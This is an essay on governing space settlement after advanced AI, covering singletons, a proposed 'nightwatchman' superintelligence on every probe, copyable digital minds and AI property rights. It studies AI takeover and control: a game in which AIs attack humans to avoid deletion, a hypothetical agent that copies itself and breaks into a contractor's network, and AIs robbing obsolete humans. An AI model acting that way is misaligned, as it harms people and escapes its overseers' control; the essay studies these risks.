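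In *Gaming the Future*, written with Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, Duettmann (2024) applies similar ideas to a world with advanced AI. Because people and AIs will want very different things, she would rely on voluntary deals, which people tend to accept only when they expect to benefit. She worries about governments that concentrate the power to use violence without checks and balances. She wants many parties to monitor and check one another, rather than one party watching everyone, and software secure enough that nobody can turn other people's machines into weapons. Duettmann concedes that such systems are hard to envision. They would also need to be nearly perfect in a world where one undetected person could destroy a city.

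A right to leave is only useful if people can use it. A person who wants to leave has to

- know that there are other places to live,
- be able to travel to one,
- find one that will let them in,
- still be capable of wanting to go.

Space makes the second of these much harder. At a tenth of light speed, a journey from the nearest star to the Sun takes 42 years. *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance* argues that settlements that are hard to leave and need rigid organisation to survive may rarely become Western-style democracies. Robert Zubrin, who campaigns for settling Mars, replies that few people would move to a tyrannical colony. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, does not think this justifies unrestrained freedom in space. Zubrin's reply also does little for people born in the colony.

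Nozick's argument also has an economic weakness. In his model, communities compete for members by offering each person benefits worth up to what that person adds. If machines did all the work, most people would add little, and a ruler might not mind if they left. Communities would have more reason to compete for people who could bring a share of the Sun's output with them. Making these shares inalienable would better protect the right to leave, because people could not have sold them to the local ruler years earlier.

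### One protector of property

People who doubt that independent powers can stay at peace would rather have a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines this as a world order with a single decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes and the allocation of land. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship, because the definition doesn't depend on how the decision-maker treats people.

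Yudkowsky argued for a benign singleton in *Singletons Rule OK*, a November 2008 blog post replying to Hanson. If many agents have "root permissions on matter", meaning they can rearrange anything at will, and any of them can attack any other, they will all spend huge amounts of energy on defence and deterrence. Without a central system of property rights, they will also waste resources racing for unclaimed space. A singleton that kept the peace would let owners put their resources to better use. His Sysop would have been such a singleton.

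This is an unusual argument for central power, since it appeals to people who care about property and dislike government. Its strength depends on how many resources defence takes. If Beren is right, a prepared galaxy could protect itself with a fairly small part of what it has, so a singleton would save it few resources. Defence between neighbouring planets or stars takes more, so Yudkowsky's argument is stronger there.

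Many of his readers replied that power would corrupt the singleton. Others answered that humans evolved their greed for power, and a designer need not build it into an AI. They have a point, but an AI can have bad aims without being corrupt in the human way, and a singleton has no rival to correct its mistakes.

Nozick tried to show that a minimal state, which only protects people against violence, theft and fraud and enforces contracts, could arise without violating anyone's rights. People would hire agencies to protect them, and the strongest agency in each area would win nearly all the customers. It would then stop people who had not joined from enforcing their own claims by unreliable methods, and compensate them with protection. This argument works only while the agency is stronger than every person outside it. An owner whose machines could defeat the agency would have no reason to accept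 its terms, so a minimal enforcer would have to exist before anyone became that strong.

### The nightwatchman on every probe

The most developed proposal for a minimal enforcer in space is named after the nightwatchman state, an old term for Nozick's kind of state. Forethought set it out in August 2026, building on the remark in the supplement to *AI 2040* that every interstellar probe might have to carry a superintelligence.

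Forethought begins by explaining why punishment after the fact would fail. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. Because punishing the conqueror would take a lot of resources, each neighbour would prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others. If defence is easier than attack, they might not be able to punish the conqueror at all. If someone triggered vacuum decay, nobody would be left to punish them, and punishing someone for torture would not undo the harm.

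Contracts have the same problem. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to devote some resources to hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, because Andy in Andromeda cares about it. In return, Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. From far away, computers running happy copies of Earl look much like any other computers, so Earl can't easily tell whether Andy is keeping the bargain. Even if Earl finds out that Andy isn't, the news takes over two million years to reach him, and he will have kept his side of the deal all that time.

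The enforcer therefore has to be present wherever people are, and it has to act before anyone breaks a rule. Forethought's sketch works like this:

1. People agree on the rules and build the nightwatchman before any capable probe leaves the solar system, even if this delays settlement.
2. A nightwatchman travels on each probe and keeps a decisive advantage over everyone in the colony. It may have to monitor industry there and check that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.
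3. It lets a new probe leave the colony only if the probe carries a copy of the nightwatchman and the launch follows any rules against wasteful racing.
4. It stops anyone from seizing other people's resources, risking the destruction of the universe, or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It or a trusted delegate probably has to inspect how the colonists use their computers.
5. People in different systems can ask their nightwatchmen to enforce a contract, so that Earl and Andy can trust each other.
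6. It might also collect taxes for things that benefit everyone, such as defence against aliens.
7. It accepts new rules from legitimate authorities, for example after everyone votes for another prohibition or when someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe.

Apart from these rules, colonists would govern themselves as they liked. Slow probes, or probes that cannot copy themselves, might not need a nightwatchman. But people could not safely launch fast, self-copying probes first and send nightwatchmen later, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower them.

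The last step is hardest over long distances. If voters in the Milky Way and Andromeda had to decide together, the question would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the votes would take as long to come back, and the result would take as long again to reach Andromeda. The old rule would stay in force for those 7.5 million years. A new danger discovered in one colony could destroy its neighbours before any update arrived, so the local nightwatchman would have to recognise it without help. Forethought expects people to learn nearly all the relevant physics before they leave, which would make such updates unnecessary. The most distant settlements will eventually be unable to receive any messages.

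The first step assumes much of what the proposal needs to achieve. Someone in the solar system has to be able to stop every owner of self-copying machines from launching a probe without a nightwatchman, and one such launch could spoil the scheme. A common enforcer therefore matters most in the solar system, before settlement begins. The governments in *AI 2040* have years to arrange this because they delay superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

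### What the nightwatchman would cost

Forethought acknowledges that sending out the nightwatchmen would be a lock-in event. Rules that are too broad and too hard to change could stop moral progress forever, while if they are too narrow or too easy to change, someone will find a way around them or rewrite them. Forethought wants people to settle the final version only after careful reflection, and thinks the scheme may come close to the minimum lock-in needed to prevent a catastrophe. It contrasts the scheme with alternatives such as filling the universe with hedonium or letting one wise AI make every important decision.

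If the nightwatchmen were all identical, a hidden flaw in their design would also leave every colony facing an uncontrollable machine at the same time. Using different designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one design was flawed. The table assumes that each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, independent of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that some colony has a failed nightwatchman | Chance that every colony does |
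|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 1% | 1% |
| Ten designs, one in each colony | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Three designs in every colony, two of which must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Ten designs are safer against dangers that stay in one colony, such as a local tyranny, because most of the universe would survive any failure. One design is safer against vacuum decay, because a single failure anywhere could destroy every colony the bubble could reach. Putting three designs in every colony looks better than one on both counts, and it resembles the mutual checking that Duettmann recommends. This arrangement would fail if designers made the same mistake three times, or if one flawed machine could overpower the other two.

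Forethought wants the expected number of nightwatchman failures, across every settled system and the whole future, to be far below one. At least 10²¹ stars are within reach. If people settled them all and each star's nightwatchman had an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of ever failing, about a billion would fail. Forethought thinks that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software might make the necessary reliability possible, though it isn't possible now.

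The nightwatchman would need to notice anyone building a superweapon, preparing a launch or trying to disable it, which could require surveillance of every large factory in every system. Some people would see this as incompatible with freedom or privacy however well the machine behaved. Forethought would make the nightwatchman stricter about greater dangers, so that a few people might get away with not paying taxes but nobody could come close to triggering vacuum decay. The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once the expansion of space had separated the galaxies for good. Most lives might come after that, and those people would live unwatched but with nothing to protect them from a cruel local ruler.

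Forethought would not trust any present government with these powers, because the tools that catch terrorists also catch dissidents. It says it would probably oppose its own proposal unless engineers could guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. This condition is right, but the guarantee would have to cover how the machine interprets words like "suffering" as well as its software. Nobody knows how to prove that a machine has understood a moral term correctly.

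### A democracy for the solar system

Crawford thinks that people need more than a minimal enforcer. Climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and badly regulated technology are problems that separate governments handle poorly, so he expects people eventually to need a world government, and later an interplanetary one. It would be a federation in which the highest level dealt only with matters that lower levels could not handle, and each colony ran its own affairs. He would build it gradually, starting with a stronger United Nations and a world space agency. Voters could also use such a government to tax the owners of space resources and spend the money on things that everyone needs, which a minimal enforcer might never do.

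In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people should not colonise other worlds, because he fears that an interplanetary government would become a tyranny. He argues that a republic governing only Earth would have no outside enemies, but that fear of colonies would push it towards dictatorship. Crawford replies that colonies should belong to the federation from the start, so that they never become a foreign threat. His example is the United States, which added 37 states to the original 13 without any of them becoming a dictatorship. He acknowledges that there was one civil war and that American institutions have recently come under considerable strain.

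The solar system isn't too large to govern. Crawford borrows Deudney's idea of "effective distance", the time a message takes to travel between two places. A signal takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto, while a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 could take weeks. The comparison doesn't extend to other stars. Forethought mentions Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months. A signal travels a quarter of a light year in that time, and the nearest star is over four light years away. *Governments might prefer bringing resources back* argues that no government in the solar system could effectively govern settlements beyond, at most, the nearest few stars. It suggests that governments might therefore prefer to fetch resources from other systems without settling anyone there.

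In 1794, farmers in western Pennsylvania rebelled against a federal tax on whiskey, and President Washington sent nearly 13,000 militiamen. The rebellion collapsed because the farmers had only muskets. If any one of them could have destroyed Philadelphia, then the capital, Congress would probably have repealed the tax. A democracy can tax the owners of star-sized machines only if it is stronger than all of them. The alternative is to keep the machines in public hands and pay citizens the income.

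Near home, a democracy could be the "legitimate authority" that Forethought leaves undefined, and the nightwatchmen could enforce its laws in places too distant for it to govern. Colonists there would have no practical vote on those laws. Even at home, somebody would have to decide whether each copy of a digital mind gets its own vote.

### A colony that tortures digital minds

Suppose a colony around a distant star creates a million digital minds and tortures them for entertainment. It threatens nobody else and lets any of its citizens leave.

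Deterrence would do nothing here, since the colony has not attacked anyone. A horrified neighbour could invade, but if defence has the advantage, the invasion would probably fail.

Theories of voluntary community imply that the colony is wrong but offer limited means of stopping it. The victims never agreed to join and cannot leave, so the colony breaks the one rule that Nozick and Kukathas share, provided that digital minds count as persons. Nozick's framework has a central authority that could make the colony let them leave. Kukathas has no authority above the separate communities and distrusts people who want to create one, so the victims would depend on their neighbours' goodwill.

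A nightwatchman would be present and strong enough to act, but Forethought's rules might not cover a case with a million victims. They forbid astronomical suffering, which Forethought describes as many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, so a million victims fall far below that threshold. The rules could set a lower one, but enforcing it would require closer surveillance. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At that rate a million minds would need 20 megawatts, the output of a small power station, and an AI that watched only large factories would miss them. To be sure of finding every computer running such minds, the nightwatchman would have to look inside nearly all computers.

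A democracy could make it illegal to torture any mind of any size, as many countries already do for animals. Its inspectors could probably enforce this law within the solar system as well as they enforce other laws, though not perfectly. Around a distant star, the democracy would again have to rely on the nightwatchman.

The case therefore gives even people who dislike central power a reason to want an enforcer stronger than the colony. Making sure that no mind is tortured would take far more surveillance than Forethought wants, so anyone who puts privacy first has to accept that some victims will go unnoticed.

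### A community that keeps its children faithful

Now suppose a religious community founds its own colony. It harms nobody, and its constitution lets any adult leave on the next ship, but nobody has ever asked to. From birth, each child has an AI tutor that knows the child better than any parent could, answers every doubt as it arises, and makes sure the child grows up devout.

Ordinary parents also try to pass on their beliefs, and most people think they have a right to. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, two years before the law allowed. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that the Court had not considered what the children might want. But Amish parents do not always succeed. Roughly 15% of people who grow up Amish do not join the church, and those who do have had some chance to see how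 their neighbours live.

Every earlier attempt to fix a creed for ever relied on human teachers, who died, doubted or lost arguments. An AI tutor removes that source of change. One reader of *AI 2040* doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same beliefs for more than a couple of thousand years, and thought that few people would deliberately lock themselves in. Another replied that once one believer did, others would do the same to prove their loyalty. The second reader's prediction seems more likely where a community already rewards displays of faith.

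Kukathas would leave the colony alone, since nobody is stopping anyone from leaving. Nozick thought that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, but recognised that a strict community might not want its young people to hear about a sexually free one a hundred miles away. He gave no solution. Knowing the alternatives would not be enough in this case, because the tutor could describe them all accurately and still make sure that no child wanted them.

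Independent powers would have no reason to interfere with a colony whose residents are unable to question its creed. A nightwatchman would not be allowed to, because Forethought wants it to prevent only harms on a galactic scale and otherwise let people live as they wish. If thousands of such colonies spread, they could end up occupying much of the galaxy without anyone breaking a rule.

A democracy could require schools, outside visitors or limits on what tutors may do. But the same power would let a majority train everybody's children to agree with it. Closed communities have good historical reasons to fear this. The United States and Canadian governments took many Indigenous children from their families and sent them to boarding schools meant to erase their languages and religions.

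A narrower rule, also suggested in the discussion of *AI 2040*, might satisfy more people. It would forbid permanent commitments unless people have some awareness of what they are giving up. A community could then teach what it liked but could not use an AI to make doubt impossible. At some age, each young person would spend time away from the tutor, hear from people who live differently, and receive a guaranteed offer of passage and a place to live. A nightwatchman could enforce this without judging anyone's religion. The community would lose some privacy and probably some members.

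The enforcer would need a way to tell whether members had a real choice to leave. One sign would be that some of them do. If nobody has left a community for ten generations, either it is extraordinarily good or it has found a way to remove the wish to leave. A community of digital minds could avoid this test by having no children and instead copying adults who already share its beliefs, since each copy would be as sincere as the original.

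## Who is entitled to a share when people can be copied

Copying adults would break any rule that counts people. A digital mind is an AI or a copy of a human mind running on a computer, and anyone with spare hardware could copy it like any other file. "One person, one share" and "one person, one vote" work today partly because a new person takes nine months to make and many years to raise.

Suppose nine billion people hold equal claims to the Sun's output and one of them, Mara, makes a billion digital copies of herself. If the copies count as claimants, there are now ten billion. Mara and her copies together get 10% of the output, and each other person's share falls by a tenth, from 4.3 × 10¹⁶ watts to 3.8 × 10¹⁶. If Mara and all her copies each made one new copy per round, her group would pass a billion after 30 rounds and outnumber the rest of humanity after 34. A couple with eight children,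 whose descendants all had eight too, would need ten generations, or about 250 years, to reach a billion. Those descendants would belong equally to other families.

Copies would also need little power. At the 20 watts a human brain uses, a billion copies need 20 gigawatts, less than a millionth of one person's original share. Everyone else would have the same reason to copy themselves, so the result would be like the race for unclaimed space, except that people would compete by making copies instead of launching rockets. With billions of competitors, nearly all the Sun's output would go to running copies, which is a waste unless the copies' lives are worth having.

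Votes raise a further problem, because digital minds who formed a huge majority could claim control of welfare payments and of property law itself, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. With such a majority, Mara's copies could vote to abolish even an inalienable share of the Sun. In *Ideas wanted*, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked readers of the LessWrong forum how much of democracy could or should survive this problem.

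### Rules for counting copies

The simplest rule gives shares only to people alive on a chosen date. The date has to be in the past, or people will copy themselves before it arrives. Children born after the date would get no share, and copies made after it would remember owning a share of the Sun that now belonged only to the original. The rule must also settle whether people keep their shares if the scan that turns them into programs destroys their brains. They would probably expect to, and Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think an accurate enough emulation could count as survival.

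Another rule divides Mara's share among her copies, so copying herself doesn't increase the total. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar rule for votes, under which people who duplicate themselves split their voting power. Each of Mara's billion copies would still receive 43 megawatts, enough to run two million human brains.

The rule is harder to defend when we consider children. If every newborn gets a full share, Mara's baby receives a billion times as much as her copy, though both are new people who didn't choose how they began. Identical twins each get a full vote, though they start as one embryo. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings who function alike and have the same experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist. They add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, and that the ease of copying might justify different rules.

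Mara could also edit her copies until the law counted them as new people. A rule that gave less weight to voters with similar minds would not stop her, because she could change the copies' favourite colours and leave their politics alone. If digital minds came to outnumber humans a thousand to one, dividing one vote among a person's copies would let a tiny minority decide when to delete everyone else.

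Treating a person and their copies as one person works only for a short time after copying. Bostrom and Shulman note that the law already holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and suggest that closely related copies could share rights and responsibilities in a similar way. But copies who had spent ten years apart would have different jobs and friends, and few people would jail all of them for a murder that one committed.

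*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how soon the law may have to decide how to count copies. In its example, an AI agent asked to speed up a home internet connection makes seventeen copies of itself, and an AI in the resulting swarm breaks into a defence contractor's network. The law would have to decide whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen. The paper proposes an "algorithmic corporation", a company that humans own and AIs run, which can hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Only an AI holding the company's digital certificate could act for it. AIs would have good reason to share the certificate only with others that had the same goals, and badly run companies would lose their money and disappear.

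Legal personhood would help a court decide who pays damages, but it would not help divide the Sun per head. Companies are legal persons too, and anyone could register a thousand of them, so only their human owners could count.

Requiring a licence to copy would deal with the problem before the copies exist. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Human societies would surely restrict its use, so restricting the creation of digital minds in the same way need not be prejudice. The maker might need a permit from a fixed quota, or might have to post a bond large enough to support the new minds.

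Enforcing limits on copying people would mean looking inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital inspector that reports whether a crime is taking place and then erases its memory of everything else. Society would still have to decide how to treat illegal copies that already exist. Giving them full shares would reward whoever made them, but giving them nothing would punish them for someone else's crime. Bostrom and Shulman would consider limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced minds.

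The last candidate gives each newcomer a claim on whoever made them, much like child support. A maker might die, go bankrupt or hide the money, so the bond matters here too. If the law required a megawatt for each new mind, Mara's share would cover 43 billion copies, and someone who had sold their share could make none. A company could also try to avoid a claim based on need by designing minds that wanted almost nothing. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a mind's consent means little if its maker designed it to consent.

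A bond paid in advance seems the best of these rules for property, because it protects both the newcomers and everyone else's shares. It does nothing about votes, and none of the other rules gives copies a fair say without letting Mara buy an election. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* doubts that categories borrowed from human rights will survive advanced AI. Minds that can split and merge may not be countable, and a rule that charges for the computing power they use would handle that better than one that counts individuals.

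### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Counting claimants would be hard even if every mind benefited equally from a watt of sunlight, and digital minds might benefit far more than humans. Shulman and Bostrom call a mind with a superhuman ability to turn resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary", a less pejorative term for Nozick's "utility monster". They list nine ways such minds could arise, including needing fewer resources to run, thinking faster and feeling pleasures more intense than a human brain can produce.

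In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds alive for a year. A digital mind would then get 120 times as much life as a human from the same energy. The table shows how to divide the energy that would keep one human alive for 121 months.

| Rule | Human receives | Digital mind receives | Human lives for | Digital mind lives for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
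| As much life as possible in total | 0 units | 121 units | No time | 1,210 years |
| Equal energy | 60.5 units | 60.5 units | 5 years | 605 years |
| Equal length of life | 120 units | 1 unit | 10 years | 10 years |

The efficient mind gets everything under the first rule and almost nothing under the last, so it threatens human holdings mainly if people want to maximise total welfare. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* makes a related point, arguing that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish one mind that outweighs a human from many minds that do so jointly. If people favour equal shares, only the number of minds threatens human holdings.

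Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise that gives digital super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01% could satisfy nearly everyone. Someone who wanted to maximize total welfare would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything, and they guess that ordinary humans might find it over 90% as good as having everything themselves. If humans got 0.01% of the Sun's output, each of nine billion people would have 4.2 × 10¹² watts, over a fifth of all the power humanity uses now.

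The hard part would be keeping the bargain once humans were a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it. This would mean designing voters to support a chosen outcome, and many people would object to anyone designing human children that way. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so no neutral choice is available. That is a fair reply, but a tyrant could use the same argument to defend creating minds loyal to him.

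### The return to subsistence

Even if people agreed on how to count, the population could outgrow its resources. If a civilisation spreads in every direction at a steady speed, the volume it has reached after t years grows by a fraction of about 3/t a year. That is 3% after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million. A population that kept growing by even 1% a year would eventually outgrow this volume, and wealth per head would fall until people had barely enough to stay alive.

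Robin Hanson has long argued that unregulated population growth would eventually outpace the economy. Economic growth must slow, he points out, because even doubling once a century would multiply income by 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. People in richer countries now have fewer children, but groups such as the Hutterites still grow quickly. A group that started as a millionth of humanity and doubled every 25 years would match the rest of humanity in about 500 years if the rest stayed constant. Hanson thinks only strong central control could prevent such groups from outgrowing the economy.

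Copying would let the population reach the limit much sooner. At 20 watts per mind, the Sun's whole output could run 1.9 × 10²⁵ minds, a number that a population of nine billion would reach after 51 doublings.

| The population doubles every | Years until the Sun supports only 20 watts each |
|---|---|
| 70 years, or growth of about 1% a year | About 3,600 |
| 25 years | About 1,300 |
| Year | 51 |
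| Month | About 4 |

Humans would run out of energy before digital minds did, because a human body needs about 100 watts of food energy and growing the food takes much more. Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that if digital minds qualified for a universal basic income and kept multiplying, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive.

One reply is that subsistence need not mean suffering. Poor people suffer because they are hungry, cold or ill, and a digital mind that gets its 20 watts would be none of these. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes copies of human minds who earn little more than their running costs but live in luxurious virtual surroundings. Some optimists add that miserable people don't think better than happy ones, so competition would not favour misery. They also argue that if the cheapest machinery isn't conscious, it can't suffer.

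These arguments show that life at subsistence could be good, not that it would be. Competition would favour the minds that did the most work for the least energy, and a mind with no income to spare could not pay for anything that didn't help it compete. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead to ageing minds being deleted and replaced by newer versions on the same hardware, which could mean enormous numbers of very short lives.

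A second reply is that not everyone has to end up poor. If each group must support its own copies, people who make none can stay rich while others divide their wealth among more copies. Under a per-head division, each new copy reduces everyone's share, including the shares of people who make none.

### AI systems as owners

Mara's copies have some claim to be people because Mara is one. An AI that was never a copy of a human needs a different argument. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages because this would make war with humans less likely. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs can feel anything.

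Salib and Goldstein start with AIs whose goals differ from ours and whose owners may delete or retrain them at any time. The table gives the payoffs they assign to each choice.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Threatening to punish AIs does not deter them, because they already expect humans to switch them off. Giving AIs a right not to be deleted helps only if the payoffs are favourable, and humans would be tempted to withdraw it later because honouring it takes value from them.

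Trade changes the incentives because both sides gain from it. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each exchange, such as a vaccine for some computing time, is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won with a surprise attack.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that adding it would generally just mean more exchanges. That is true only when discounting is slight. If each exchange is worth 0.06% less than the one before, the total approaches 5,000 but never passes it. With one exchange a day, this means valuing next year's gains about 20% less than this year's, so the argument still works for patient traders. They also recognise that if either side expects an attack, its best choice is still to attack first.

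Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that if AIs were short of computer chips, they might hire humans for work such as maintaining servers, even if the AIs could do it better, to save the chips for more valuable tasks. But if AIs were short of energy, they would do the work themselves and have reason to take the power that keeps humans alive. Energy would be short when people were competing for the Sun's last unused light, so the argument is much stronger for the years before a swarm of collectors surrounds the Sun than for the years afterwards.

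Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every human right. They think rights to reproduce freely, improve themselves and keep their activities private would make humans less safe, partly because AIs could quickly outnumber humans.

A reader of the LessWrong post *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author replied that humans might remain better at some work, or at least remain worth hiring. That would protect human wages for a while, but not humans' share of ownership. Trammell and Patel forecast that new fortunes will stay with today's investors, but they assume that investors will own the AIs. If AIs kept what they earned, they could overtake today's owners as industrialists overtook the landed aristocracy.

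In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi gives a reason for AIs to respect human property even when humans have nothing to sell. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and seize Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion. Assadi thinks they don't, mainly because every other owner would then fear being next and stop investing. AIs with savings would have the same fear if human property were seized. Assadi adds that if AIs had property rights, companies would have to build AIs that wanted to repay their training costs, giving the companies a commercial reason to solve alignment, the problem of making AIs want what people intend.

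Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, but accepts that the argument fails in some cases. A single AI that quickly outgrew everyone else would have no fellow owners to frighten. AIs that cooperated almost perfectly could rob humans and still trust one another. In a post last edited in January 2026, Assadi put the chance of AI software improving itself explosively at 5 to 10%. AI has taken on more AI research since then, so this estimate may now be too low.

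The most serious objection comes from Filan, in the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Humans who produced nothing would be an obvious group to rob, and AIs that still worked could rob them without fearing for their own property. Assadi answered that AIs that are useful now will later become obsolete, so they would not want a rule that lets others rob the useless. Filan pointed out that progress might eventually stop. The last generation of AIs would then have nothing to fear, and the generation before it would expect to lose its property however well it had treated humans. If everyone knew when progress would end, the same reasoning could remove the deterrent for every earlier generation, including today's. The deterrent works only while each generation thinks it might be replaced and would be protected if it were.

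Filan also noted that AIs could run more copies of themselves on hardware they seized, which makes conquest more tempting for them than for humans. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the victims could destroy theirs and leave the conqueror with nothing.

*AI welfare vs. AI rights* includes the objection that economic rights shift attention from the most vulnerable AIs to the most powerful. The objection is right about which AIs these arguments help. An AI that could suffer but had nothing to trade would get no protection from arguments based on Salib and Goldstein's game or Assadi's nervous investors. It would need laws against cruelty, as animals do.

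### The unborn and the dead

Like Mara's copies, people born after a division arrive when the shares have already been handed out. Some philosophers hold that morality concerns the happiness of people who exist and gives us no reason to create more happy people, so nobody owes anything to people who may never exist. Shulman and Bostrom reject the strict version of this view because it would also imply that there is no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations. Even if nobody has a claim to be born, people who are born later can have a claim to fair treatment.

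Releasing space resources in stages, or returning each share to a common pool when its holder dies, would leave something for people who come into existence later. In a constant population of nine billion with 80-year lives, about 110 million shares would return each year, enough for every newborn. If only one person in 2,000 died each year, 4.5 million would return.

The dead have a weaker claim. Bostrom and Shulman think it very plausible that they should get more than 1% of humanity's allocation, perhaps to be used for carrying out their wishes or building approximate replicas of them. They also think it possible that past generations should count equally. In that case, nine billion living people would be left with about 8%, because roughly 109 billion people have died. Whoever built the replicas would have the same reason as Mara to make many of them.

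## How much unequal shares matter when everyone is rich

Whoever the claimants are, some may get far more than others. Suppose Leila, the poorest person alive, gets a moon the size of Earth's, while Hugo gets a thousand galaxies. If Leila's moon is as far from a Sun-like star as ours is, it receives about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight, nearly 700 times as much power as humanity uses now. If Hugo's galaxies are like the Milky Way, they give off about 3 × 10²⁴ times as much power as Leila's moon receives.

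Scott Alexander thinks people like Leila would be fine. *on owning galaxies* ridicules the worry about an underclass "owning mere continents or major planets", because it doubts that anybody's property will survive. The critic of the epilogue to *AI 2040* assumes that property will survive, and thinks a permanent underclass is worth preventing even if its members are rich by the standards of 2026. The critic and Alexander could agree about how much Leila would have and still disagree about whether she has reason to object to Hugo owning galaxies.

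### Equality, priority and sufficiency

In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two reasons people object to such gaps. Those he calls telic egalitarians believe that inequality is bad in itself, so Hugo's galaxies make the world worse in one respect even if Leila never hears of him. Deontic egalitarians object to injustice instead, for example when officials divide common property unequally for no good reason. Some of them would have no objection if nobody had divided the galaxies and Hugo's machines had arrived first. But Parfit doubted that luck gives anyone a title to property, and thought that manna doesn't belong to someone just because it falls into their lap.

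Parfit separates these views by imagining a world in which nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic, and half of humanity lives on each side without knowing that the other half exists. One half is at 100 on a scale of well-being and the other is at 200. In another version of this world, everyone is at 140. The average is lower in the equal version, and the inequality in the other version can't cause envy or oppression between the two halves. Anyone who prefers the equal version because it is equal must therefore think that inequality is bad in itself.

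The expansion of space will eventually divide the real universe in a similar way. Once Leila's and Hugo's descendants live in galaxies that can never exchange a signal, the inequality between them can do no further harm. A deontic egalitarian could still condemn whoever set the original shares, but only a telic egalitarian would regret the inequality for its own sake.

If a disaster destroyed Hugo's galaxies, left him with one moon and helped nobody, telic egalitarians would have to call this an improvement in one respect. Parfit named this problem the Levelling Down Objection. Some egalitarians reply that the loss would outweigh the improvement, so they would never favour such a disaster overall. Parfit (2012) found this reply inadequate, because a theory can also be wrong about what counts as an improvement.

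The Priority View avoids the problem. On this view, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, but how they compare with others doesn't matter in itself. Parfit gives the analogy of people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them. On this view, Leila has a stronger claim than Hugo to the next benefit, but a much weaker one than a hungry person has today, because she is so much better off.

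In *On Inequality* (2015), Harry Frankfurt defends sufficiency, the view that what matters morally is that everyone has enough. Once they do, he thinks, nobody has a complaint just because somebody else has more. By most present standards Leila has more than enough. But those standards are based on a life of about 80 years, and Leila might live much longer.

### Drexler's thousandfold gain

Most disputes over resources occur when the total is nearly fixed. The engineer Eric Drexler (2018) argued in a talk that an enormous rise in the total would change what is worth fighting for. He coined no new theory of ownership here, but used "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, to mean the range of outcomes in which every party gains a great deal.

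For illustration, Drexler assumed that benefit follows the logarithm of resources, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. The table applies this to two parties, A and B, who start with one unit each. Each party's benefit is the base-10 logarithm of what it holds.

| Outcome | A holds | B holds | A's benefit | B's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total grows by half, equal split | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
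| Total grows by half, A takes 90% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.43 | −0.52 |
| Total grows to 2,000, equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Total grows to 2,000, A takes 90% | 1,800 | 200 | 3.26 | 2.30 |

Suppose A and B each own one unit of wealth, and each person's utility is the base-10 logarithm of what they own. Their total wealth will grow, and A can either split it equally or take 90% of it. If the total grows by only half, to 3 units, the unequal split leaves B with 0.3 units, less than B had before. If it grows a thousandfold, to 2,000 units, B gets 200 even from the unequal split, and A's utility rises by only 0.26 from taking 1,800 units instead of 1,000.

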